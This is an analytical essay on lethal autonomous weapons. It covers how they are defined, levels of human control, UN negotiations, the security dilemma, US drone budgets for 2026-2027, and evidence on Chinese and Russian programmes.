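# Lethal autonomous weapons and the AI arms race between great powers and smaller states

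## Autonomous weapons, human control and the security dilemma

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call it a lethal autonomous weapon, and campaigners call it a killer robot. Such weapons predate modern AI. Since about 1980, navies have relied on radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. Those guns fire at missiles and aircraft, mostly where there are no civilians. Better sensors and image-recognition software can now recognise targets in much less orderly surroundings, and the international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects such weapons to be used against more kinds of target in more kinds of place. Governments that build them often give a rival's programme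 as the reason to hurry.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definitions of autonomous weapons are based on what the weapon does. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A weapon that a person supervises and can override still counts if it can attack without further input.

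The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, applies nearly the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. None of this requires AI, and the ICRC counts land mines as crude autonomous weapons. Because a sensor match triggers the attack, the person who activates the weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or precisely where or when, according to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

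For example, a crew might send out a small armed drone to look for tanks after drawing a box on a map and loading a profile of a tank. The drone searches the area inside the box with its camera, and its software flags anything warm and vehicle-sized. The software identifies a tank when it matches one of those shapes to the profile. If three tanks are in view, it selects one. Approval is the decision to attack that tank now. The drone then dives and its warhead explodes.

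Software can search for, identify and select targets at every level of human control, but the levels differ in how an attack is approved. With a human in the loop, the drone attacks a selected tank only if the crew looks at the picture and presses a button. With a human on the loop, the software starts the attack itself, and the drone strikes unless the crew member watching calls it off. With the human out of the loop, the crew can neither approve nor stop the attack on a particular tank. Their last decision was to launch the drone, when they approved a search area and a target description.

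Jamming shows why the difference matters. A crew that has lost its radio link can neither approve nor veto, so a supervised drone becomes an unsupervised one unless its makers have programmed it to break off. (The loop vocabulary is common usage, not official US language. "Human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision, and US Department of Defense rules ask for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.)

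### Four systems that people confuse

| System | What picks the particular target | What steers the last stretch | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person, over a video link | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Usually a person | Software | No, if a person chose the target |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Software, using a target profile | Software | Yes |
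| Advisory targeting software | A person, from a list the software proposes | Nothing: it fires no weapon | No |

Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target, causes most of the confusion. On film it looks just like autonomy, because in both cases the weapon flies its final seconds alone. The ICRC excludes it from the definition of autonomous weapons when it only locks on to a target that someone has already chosen. One example is the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target or an operator gives it one. Earlier versions could chase a chosen target after the data link had failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but operators largely piloted them until the final dive.

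Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia, came closer to the boundary between human-controlled and autonomous attacks. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones also carried software that could identify and prioritise targets, and could correct their course after losing the pilot's signal.

Sari distinguishes advisory software from weapons because at least one human decision stands between its output and any strike. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, for example, picks out objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references phone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. But Sari notes that in some cases the operator has little left to do but confirm the output. A military could therefore hand much of its judgment to software without owning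 any autonomous weapons.

Among weapons that meet the definition, the best-known early example is Phalanx, the US Navy's ship defence gun, which more than twenty other states have adopted. It searches, assesses threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input, but a supervisor can step in, which makes it a human-on-the-loop system. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, needs less human involvement. It detects and attacks radar transmitters, and according to Just Security, it was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition thirty years ago.

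Both weapons look for things that only a military is likely to own. In October 2025, the ICRC wrote that militaries still generally used autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that a person supervised almost all of these weapons in real time. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, may be an exception. It can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio, which would make it an "out of the loop" weapon. However, the claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, an interested party.

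### What outsiders can see, and why governments disagree

The V2U is not the only weapon whose reported autonomy rests on somebody's word. The American defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", and according to Just Security the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each attack. Whether the drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on a design choice and a standing order, and film of the strike would look the same either way. The mode setting, the orders and the logs would settle the matter, but the military that carried out the attack holds all of them. Sellers are not much help, because they tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

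The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's second civil war. A 2021 UN report described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says that a human operator performs the drone's strike missions. The missing connection does not settle whether the drone was fully autonomous, because a drone with terminal guidance also flies on without one after a person has chosen the target. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, cites growing reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The capability is plausible and often documented, but it is much harder to establish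 that no human made the decision in any particular attack. The Turkish outlet Anews expressed the same caution in November 2026.

Governments also disagree on what they would be looking for. They have argued over it in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026, the convention's 128 parties gave their experts two more years.

Part of the trouble is that the word "select" is ambiguous. If a crew tells a drone to find tanks and the drone finds one, it is unclear who selected the tank. Sari sets out two readings. On the broad reading, the crew's choice of category is part of selecting, so people and software share the task and no weapon selects entirely by itself. On the narrow reading, only finding the particular tank counts, and the software does all of it. A government that wanted to keep its weapon outside the definition could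 use the broad reading to argue that a human had intervened.

Adding "identify" to "select and engage" creates the same loophole, because each added function is another place where a small human contribution might take a weapon out of the category. Whether to add the word was one of the most debated points at the September 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded that the chair put the word back in his next draft and tried to close the loophole with an extra line. Under that line in the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the convention's expert group on these weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), a system still falls in the category when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

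Definitions also differ on whether a weapon's capability or its intended use determines if it is autonomous. Hours before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, the chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the group had considered tests based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, by contrast, covers weapons that it intends to attack only targets an operator has selected. On a plain reading, an Altius with a person approving every shot could be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but autonomous under the test the chair described.

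People can choose a target and still lose control over what the weapon attacks. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves, from a class of targets within which the machine searches. Just Security gives a difficult example in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Pentagon guidance does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

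These arguments have practical consequences because the definition determines which weapons any later rule would cover. Turkey stated for the record that references to human control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United States wanted flexibility over human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but it lists specific deletions, such as the references to predictability and reliability.

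### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), is the standard explanation for why a government would build autonomous weapons despite being uneasy about them. The dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. This can happen even when no state intends harm. Britain, for example, wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy would threaten every other state with a coast, colonies or sea trade.

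Suppose that states A and B both have armed drones that wait for a person's approval. Dropping the approval step would make the drones faster and harder to jam, but also more likely to hit the wrong thing. Both governments would rather keep it. Their ranking follows the one Jervis takes from Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit:

| | B keeps approval | B automates |
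|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | First choice of both | A's fourth choice, B's second |
| **A automates** | A's second choice, B's fourth | Third choice of both |

Neither state would automate if each trusted the other, but A cannot be sure of B. B's leaders may misread the situation, fear that A is unreliable, or lose office to people with other ideas. If A voices these doubts, B has more reason to expect A to automate first. A then automates as insurance, B does the same, and both end up with their third choice instead of their first.

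Some illustrative numbers show how much trust restraint requires. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each state, from best to worst, and A estimates the chance that B holds back as *p*. Keeping approval is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better for A only if *p* is above one half. If being the only side without automation could mean losing a war, the worst outcome might be worth −6 instead of 1. The threshold then rises to 8/9, or about 89%, because A is more vulnerable, even though neither state has become more aggressive. Jervis holds that this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

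The ranking may be wrong. If A would most like to be the only one with automated weapons, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and A does better by automating whatever B does, at least if they play only once. Reassurance can then achieve little by itself, and restraint depends on repeated dealings or on making defection unattractive. Which ranking a real government holds is a factual question, and official papers can obscure the answer. Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. The memo compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis observes that this strongly biased the analysis. Present-day claims that a rival's autonomous weapons leave a government no choice but to build its own should be checked for the same omission.

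Technology affects how severe the dilemma is. In Jervis's account, it is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive arms look different from offensive ones. A Phalanx gun is easy to recognise as defensive because it is bolted to a ship and shoots at what comes towards it. A loitering munition that picks its own targets is harder to classify, since it can hold a border or prepare an invasion. Human approval is even harder to observe from abroad. If the Altius is any guide, it can depend on a standing order that the rival never sees. So B may hold back and still be unable to prove it, which keeps A's estimate of *p* low. Two states can remain in this position for years without being in an arms race, which requires their arms to grow abnormally fast because of the rivalry.

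## Whether states are in an arms race

In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Both opponents of such weapons and people who wanted to buy them took up the phrase "arms race". In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, warned against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre (2021) responded in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that states were competing over military AI but were not in an arms race, because they were spending too little on it.

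### Wallace's test

Scharre took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael D. Wallace, who set four conditions for an arms race:

- The military spending of two or more states grows abnormally fast at the same time.
- Their rivalry drives the growth, and not some domestic cause.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on one another.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace also gave figures for "abnormally fast" growth. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but most look for a rapid rise in spending or forces.

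Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on policy and capability. His objection concerns spending. An outside estimate for fiscal 2020 put AI research at about $5 billion of a US defence budget of over $700 billion, or roughly 0.7%. Wallace's threshold applies to growth in the whole budget, however, so AI's share alone does not show whether it is met. Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 4.5% to 10% would take another $38.5 billion in a single year. AI research would have had to grow almost ninefold to account for that increase by itself.

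He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, made the same comparison in *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report in The Indian Express. This is a good reason not to talk about an "AI arms race" in general, since most spending on AI has nothing to do with arms. It is a much weaker reason not to talk about an arms race in autonomous weapons, which are arms and which a government could count as it counts ships.

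### The newest US figures

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget category in its fiscal 2026 request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, so any update lacks comparable figures for earlier years. Even in that request, the money was hard to find because it was spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

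The sums for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, are much larger. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) adds $48.9 billion for AI, nearly all of it for computing infrastructure.

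| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5bn | AI research and development | Outside estimate |
| 2026 | $16.5bn | Autonomous and remotely operated systems ($13.4bn), counter-drone defences ($3.1bn) | Requested |
| 2027 | $74.2bn | Drones, autonomy, their logistics and counter-drone defences | Requested |
| 2027 | $48.9bn | AI infrastructure and projects | Requested |

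The drone request is about four and a half times the previous year's. The Wall Street Journal called it a tripling, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which implies a starting point nearer $25 billion, so the baseline is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the whole defence request at $1.45 trillion, 44% more than in fiscal 2026. That is far above Wallace's range for an arms race, even after inflation. The extra $58 billion or so for drones equals 5.7% of the 2026 budget, enough on its own to push an ordinary year's growth past 10%. Scharre's 2021 point that military AI was too small to move the total does not hold for the 2027 request.

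But Wallace measured what states spend, and the $53.6 billion is only a request. The Pentagon asked for it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. The regular defence bills before Congress in September contained $1.0 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office due to receive the Drone Dominance money. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

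The Senate's appropriators offered much less. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that their bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, of which an additional $3 billion is for the autonomous warfare group. Added to the group's $1.0 billion, that would give it about $4 billion instead of the $54.6 billion it wanted. It would still be about 18 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026.

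Whether the total would then be growing at an arms-race rate depends on whether one counts last year's one-off money. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials said the regular budget would rise by 22.6%, and that increase is well inside Wallace's range. But the Senate bill's $1.07 trillion is only about 6% above the $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026, which appears to include reconciliation money. Six per cent before inflation is roughly normal growth, though the bill leaves out military construction, so the true increase is somewhat higher. The Senate Appropriations Committee notes in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the bill comes to 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

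The drone money also covers more than weapons, and not all of the weapons are autonomous. Of the $53.6 billion, the Pentagon planned to spend $16.9 billion on buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion on defenses against drones, $13.5 billion on logistics, and $4.5 billion, about 8%, on software that lets machines work together. Humans pilot many of the drones in these categories by radio. No published figure separates out spending on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

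Rivalry does not explain all of the growth either. The wider request includes $29.9 billion for run-down barracks and other facilities, and $48.7 billion for critical minerals. Rogers wanted any reconciliation bill cut down to cover "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created". But the Senate committee names China and Russia among the threats behind its bill, along with Iran and North Korea. Wallace's condition that rivalry should drive the growth is probably met in part, but nobody has worked out how much of the growth rivalry explains.

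### China, Russia and the limits of counting

An arms race needs at least two states, but there is little evidence of how much China or Russia spends on these programmes, whose budgets are classified. The best estimate for China in The Indian Express is that "some researchers", whom it does not name, think its spending is comparable to America's, and no figure is given. For Russia there is no estimate, only analysts' word that it has invested in drones and autonomy and tested them in Ukraine. Wallace's test needs a growth rate, which cannot be calculated from a single vague estimate of the level of spending.

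Scharre's figure of 0.7% is out of date, and his argument that the sums are too small will no longer hold for the United States if Congress funds a good part of what the Pentagon wants. A weaker form of his verdict still holds. One government has asked for growth on the scale of an arms race, with rivalry as one of several reasons, and public figures do not show that a second government is doing the same. The researchers of 2015 may yet prove right, but major powers have pushed ahead for a decade without settling the question.

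Spending can also be a misleading measure, because a country can buy many cheap drones without adding much to its defence budget. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* describes the Pentagon's first Drone Dominance purchase, which was for about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or less than $3,000 each. The reconciliation part of the 2027 request includes 29 carrier-based F-35 fighters at about $117 million apiece, each costing as much as roughly 40,000 of the drones. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says that if Congress refuses the extra money, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. Total spending might then grow at a normal rate while the number of drones rose sharply. Wallace's test would show no arms race, although a rival counting drones would surely see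 one.

Removing human approval may cost even less, since some weapons need only a changed setting and an order. Scharre sees the danger in this step, and thinks "security dilemma" describes it better than "arms race". He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre is willing to call such a contest an "arms race in speed" in the looser, biological sense, as when predators and prey evolve against each other. It would barely show up in any state's spending records.

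### From a parade to a new command

Budgets show the size of a build-up but not its cause. One way to identify the cause is to follow a sequence of events and ask whether the rival's move caused each step or only helped to justify it. The move caused a step if that step would otherwise have happened later or not at all. It only helped to justify the step if officials were going to take it anyway and cited the rival to win support.

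In September 2025 Xi Jinping hosted Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un at a military parade in Beijing that included several models of drone able to fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Three US defence and intelligence officials told The New York Times anonymously that Pentagon officials then concluded that the American programme for unmanned combat drones was lagging behind China's. The parade plausibly caused alarm, but it could not show how well the drones' software worked, and the officials who judged that America was behind belonged to institutions that stood to gain from that judgment. The drones may also not have been autonomous weapons, since a drone can fly autonomously without choosing its own targets.

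American officials pushed companies to speed up, and in March 2026 Anduril began making self-flying combat drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. This is the best evidence in the sequence of a rival's influence. One anonymous defence official called the early start part of an effort to close the gap with China, and the aircraft, called Fury, resembles those shown at the Beijing parade. But production was already scheduled, so the parade seems to have brought it forward by a few months at most, and the evidence for even that is one official's account.

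The budget requests also don't clearly show a response to the parade. The Pentagon had asked for its $13.4 billion for autonomous systems by July 2025, before the parade, and the autonomous warfare group took over from Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones. A Chinese planner could reasonably describe the parade as a response to Replicator. The jump to $74 billion came after the parade, in April 2026, but the officials who presented it talked about Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that drones were a necessary capability "that we've seen in the battlefields", and the written request cites lessons from "recent conflicts". American planners may have learned from Ukraine what drones can do and still had China in mind as the opponent, but they would have learned that lesson without the parade.

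In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported the office as new oversight for the Pentagon's autonomous systems. This is the case where a rival's influence is hardest to see. The Pentagon had spread its autonomy money over 348 budget lines, which was reason enough to put someone in charge of it.

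On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command, led by a four-star officer and with some of the powers of a separate service. His stated reasons were technology and bureaucracy. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and he pointed to the spread of cheap, precise weapons. In the same speech he urged Congress to pass the $350 billion, Yeni Safak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reported. By mid-October the Pentagon had moved the July office into Project Agincourt, the forerunner of the command, without waiting for Congress to approve the money, according to Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in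 New Reconciliation* (2026).

These steps look more like an American programme already under way than like each side reacting to the other. The parade probably sped the programme up a little, and the war in Ukraine enlarged it a great deal. The only American action that an official has publicly tied directly to the Chinese drones is a three-month change to a production schedule, though China may well figure more in classified assessments than in speeches.

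### Whether race talk creates the race

Critics go further and conclude from such evidence that talk of a race helps to bring one about. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, argues that trying to "win" an AI arms race will cost enormous sums and could make conflicts and disasters more likely. Talk of a race can help cause one through the security dilemma. When Hegseth announced in January 2026 that he would accelerate America's "military AI dominance", he gave Chinese planners less reason to expect American restraint. If they build more as a result, his warning will look correct. Scharre cites a precedent from the First World War, when fear of French work on poison gas helped to spur Germany's own. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

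The critics can also point out that some of the people describing an arms race sell weapons. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes the Fury drone, told The New York Times that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent, for "mutually assured destruction". When Hegseth announced the new command, he also named Luckey, Elon Musk and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of the future of warfare. Luckey will therefore help advise the Pentagon on what sort of war to prepare for while his company sells drones. He may be right about the threat, but his conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with a smaller financial stake.

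Some of that evidence exists, and it is the main reply to the critics. A Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show as early as 2016, and the 2025 parade was public. Russia has used its Lancet drones in Ukraine and added autonomous targeting features to them. American officials claim more, for example that China is developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. Their interest in the matter calls for caution about that claim, but the programmes exist whether or not people in Washington call this a race. Quaranto himself writes that the United States and China are "actively racing", though he disagrees with the hawks about what to do next.

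A real rival programme can justify some response. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that competing is sometimes rational even when the other side will arm in return, but that sometimes a state would do better to hold back or seek arms control. The choice of weapon also matters, because some weapons threaten a rival more than others. In the 2027 request, the $14.4 billion for stopping drones would protect more than 250 sites, and Beijing has little reason to fear most of it. It has more reason to fear the $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems. Hegseth has said he wants one-way attack drones in the hundreds of thousands and eventually the millions, and no Chinese planner could safely treat those as defensive.

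## What China and Russia expect to gain

Chinese planners have good reason to fear American attack drones, but governments also build autonomous weapons because they hope to gain from them. American arguments for developing these weapons quickly often assume that China and Russia expect such gains. That assumption contains three claims: that Chinese and Russian leaders say they expect an advantage, that their forces are acting on that expectation, and that they will accept less safety or less human control than the United States. The leaders' statements are easy to find, but it is harder to establish what their forces are doing. The evidence is better for Russia because Ukrainian investigators can take apart the Russian drones that come down in Ukraine. There is very little public evidence on whether either country is more careless than the United States.

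### What Chinese leaders say they want

In July 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) seeks a "first-mover advantage", in DigiChina's translation. Most of the plan concerns civilian life, including hospitals, courts and traffic. The single paragraph on military uses calls for AI to support command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and does not mention weapons that choose their own targets. The plan also admits that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips.

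China's 2017 AI plan presents itself partly as a response to other countries, saying that major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for protecting national security. The United States had published its own AI research plan nine months earlier, as Scharre noted in his preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Chinese readers could therefore see the 2017 plan as an attempt to catch up with Washington, while Americans could see it as a bid to get ahead.

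The military counterpart of the plan is "intelligentization", one of three overlapping phases in China's doctrine for modernising its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Mechanization adds machinery, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI. In 2017, Xi told the PLA to speed up the AI phase. But the PLA had still released no official guidance on how it would fight a war with AI when Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He thinks the vagueness is deliberate.

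Chinese thinking is more specific about how it would use AI. The PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts, and AI would help to find the weak points and hit them sooner. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes this theory, drawing partly on Pentagon assessments. Most of this strategy depends on fast analysis, so a military could pursue it for years while a person still approved every strike.

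Chinese officers also hope that AI will let them skip a stage of military development. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the commission that runs the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", a motor racing image of a slower car that may pass on a bend when it cannot on the straight. A country that is behind in aircraft carriers, submarines and experienced crews would need decades to catch up by building up the same forces. If a new technology makes those forces matter less, the country can overtake its rivals by leading in that technology.

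History may make early adoption of AI especially attractive to China. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output in 1790 but only 6% in 1900, after Europe had industrialised and China had not. Europe's military power grew along with its industry. He concludes that early adopters of a general-purpose technology can gain a great deal, though mostly through their economies rather than through any particular weapon.

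Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. American scholars call much the same thing "hyperwar". A rough calculation shows how large groups of drones could make human approval too slow. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once. If 80 of these were attack drones and one officer needed ten seconds to approve each strike, approving them all would take over 13 minutes, in which time a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 22 kilometres. Adding officers or approving targets in batches would shorten the delay, but only software would remove it. Anyone who expects wars like this therefore has a reason to automate, even if they distrust the software.

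American leaders expect the same advantage. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, under which the United States must "aggressively adopt" military AI to keep its global preeminence. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force and predicts that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade. The main difference is that Washington wants to keep a lead that Beijing wants to take. Statements of this kind can't prove that China is seeking dominance without also proving that the United States is.

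CSET warned in a study of Chinese military writing that high-level plans are poor indicators of how a military develops AI. Sceptics can dismiss such plans as "cheap talk", but it is harder to dismiss what the PLA spends money on.

### What the PLA is buying and testing

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to fuse data from many sensors, predict political unrest, find American ships and submarines, and recommend decisions to commanders. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

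So the requests are good evidence that the PLA wants AI, but weak evidence that it wants weapons that attack by themselves, because they exclude anything classified and the researchers largely set aside requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later. The documents have also disappeared from the web, and the researchers withheld citations to them because they are sensitive, so nobody else can easily check the researchers' interpretation.

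Contracts are better evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. For 2020, CSET had found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records, or about 0.5%. The eightfold difference between the two counts does not measure growth, because the researchers assembled the samples differently and the later one covers two years instead of one.

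Swarms are the best-known part of the Chinese effort, and the part for which the evidence depends most on state media. In March 2026 state television showed a system called Atlas, in which a ground vehicle launches a swarm of drones. The state-owned arms maker CETC says that China is moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the party-run Global Times. CETC has a commercial interest in making this claim, and the newspaper has an interest in impressing China's rivals. But the company also conceded that an impressive-looking swarm is not necessarily effective in combat.

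In August 2026, a Chinese university with military ties set a record by running 116 small underwater drones together. The drones steered by camera for about 34 minutes without human help, according to Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*. The test took place in a swimming pool and involved no targets.

Research on urban warfare provides more direct evidence that people around the PLA are considering removing human approval. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked work on lethal drone swarms that could fight in cities with minimal human oversight, particularly in a war over Taiwan. This is a research ambition, and American laboratories have ambitions too, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that China only wants better advice for its commanders.

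The PLA has gone further with "loyal wingmen", drones that fly into combat alongside a piloted fighter. A brigade in southern China now has young pilots practise with simulated wingmen, according to Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026), which relies on PLA media. Chinese television has shown a real stealth drone, the GJ-11, flying beside J-20 and J-16 fighters. A US Air Force research institute separately reported that Chinese units had begun testing such combat methods by 2024. The institute may have its own reasons to take Chinese progress seriously, but it does not share Beijing's reasons for boasting, so its report lends the Chinese accounts some support. The footage cannot show who would approve an attack, though a pilot flying nearby could do so.

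These programmes also complicate the hope of overtaking on the curve, because a latecomer is supposed to benefit from having few old projects to defend, and the PLA now has many. It has spent so long and so much on AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones that they are probably skewing the lessons it takes from Ukraine and the Middle East, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank.

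### What Chinese military writers worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead, and researchers at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as being in its infancy. Officials in Washington watched China's 2025 military parade and decided that China was ahead in combat drones, so both countries can describe their own build-up as an effort to catch up.

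Many of the writers' technical worries would be familiar to Pentagon officials. They wrote that current AI could not tell combatants from civilians, that an enemy could fool image recognition with doctored inputs, and that no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. They complained that China lacked standards for such tests. Several feared that unreliable weapons would kill civilians, fire on their own side, or start a war that neither government wanted.

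China's plan to leap ahead relies on AI to make up for its lack of experienced troops, but China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data with which to train its weapons. Exercises are less intense than battle, and software trained on them may behave differently in combat. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy also said that the military still kept some of its records on paper. Simulation and methods that need less data may reduce the problem, and the writers who raise these worries recommend both. Russia, which has been fighting since 2022, does not have this shortage of combat data.

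An officer who distrusts autonomous software can still prefer it to a drone that does nothing when jammed. The writers noted that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its ground station. Some wanted better networks, and others wanted to give the drones more autonomy so that a lost link would matter less.

Political control matters too. PLA writers repeatedly stress the need for a human in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, and some in Bresnick's sample feared that people might lose control of AI altogether. The Communist Party has an added reason to worry that autonomous weapons might not follow orders, since the PLA is the party's army and the leadership has spent years purging senior officers.

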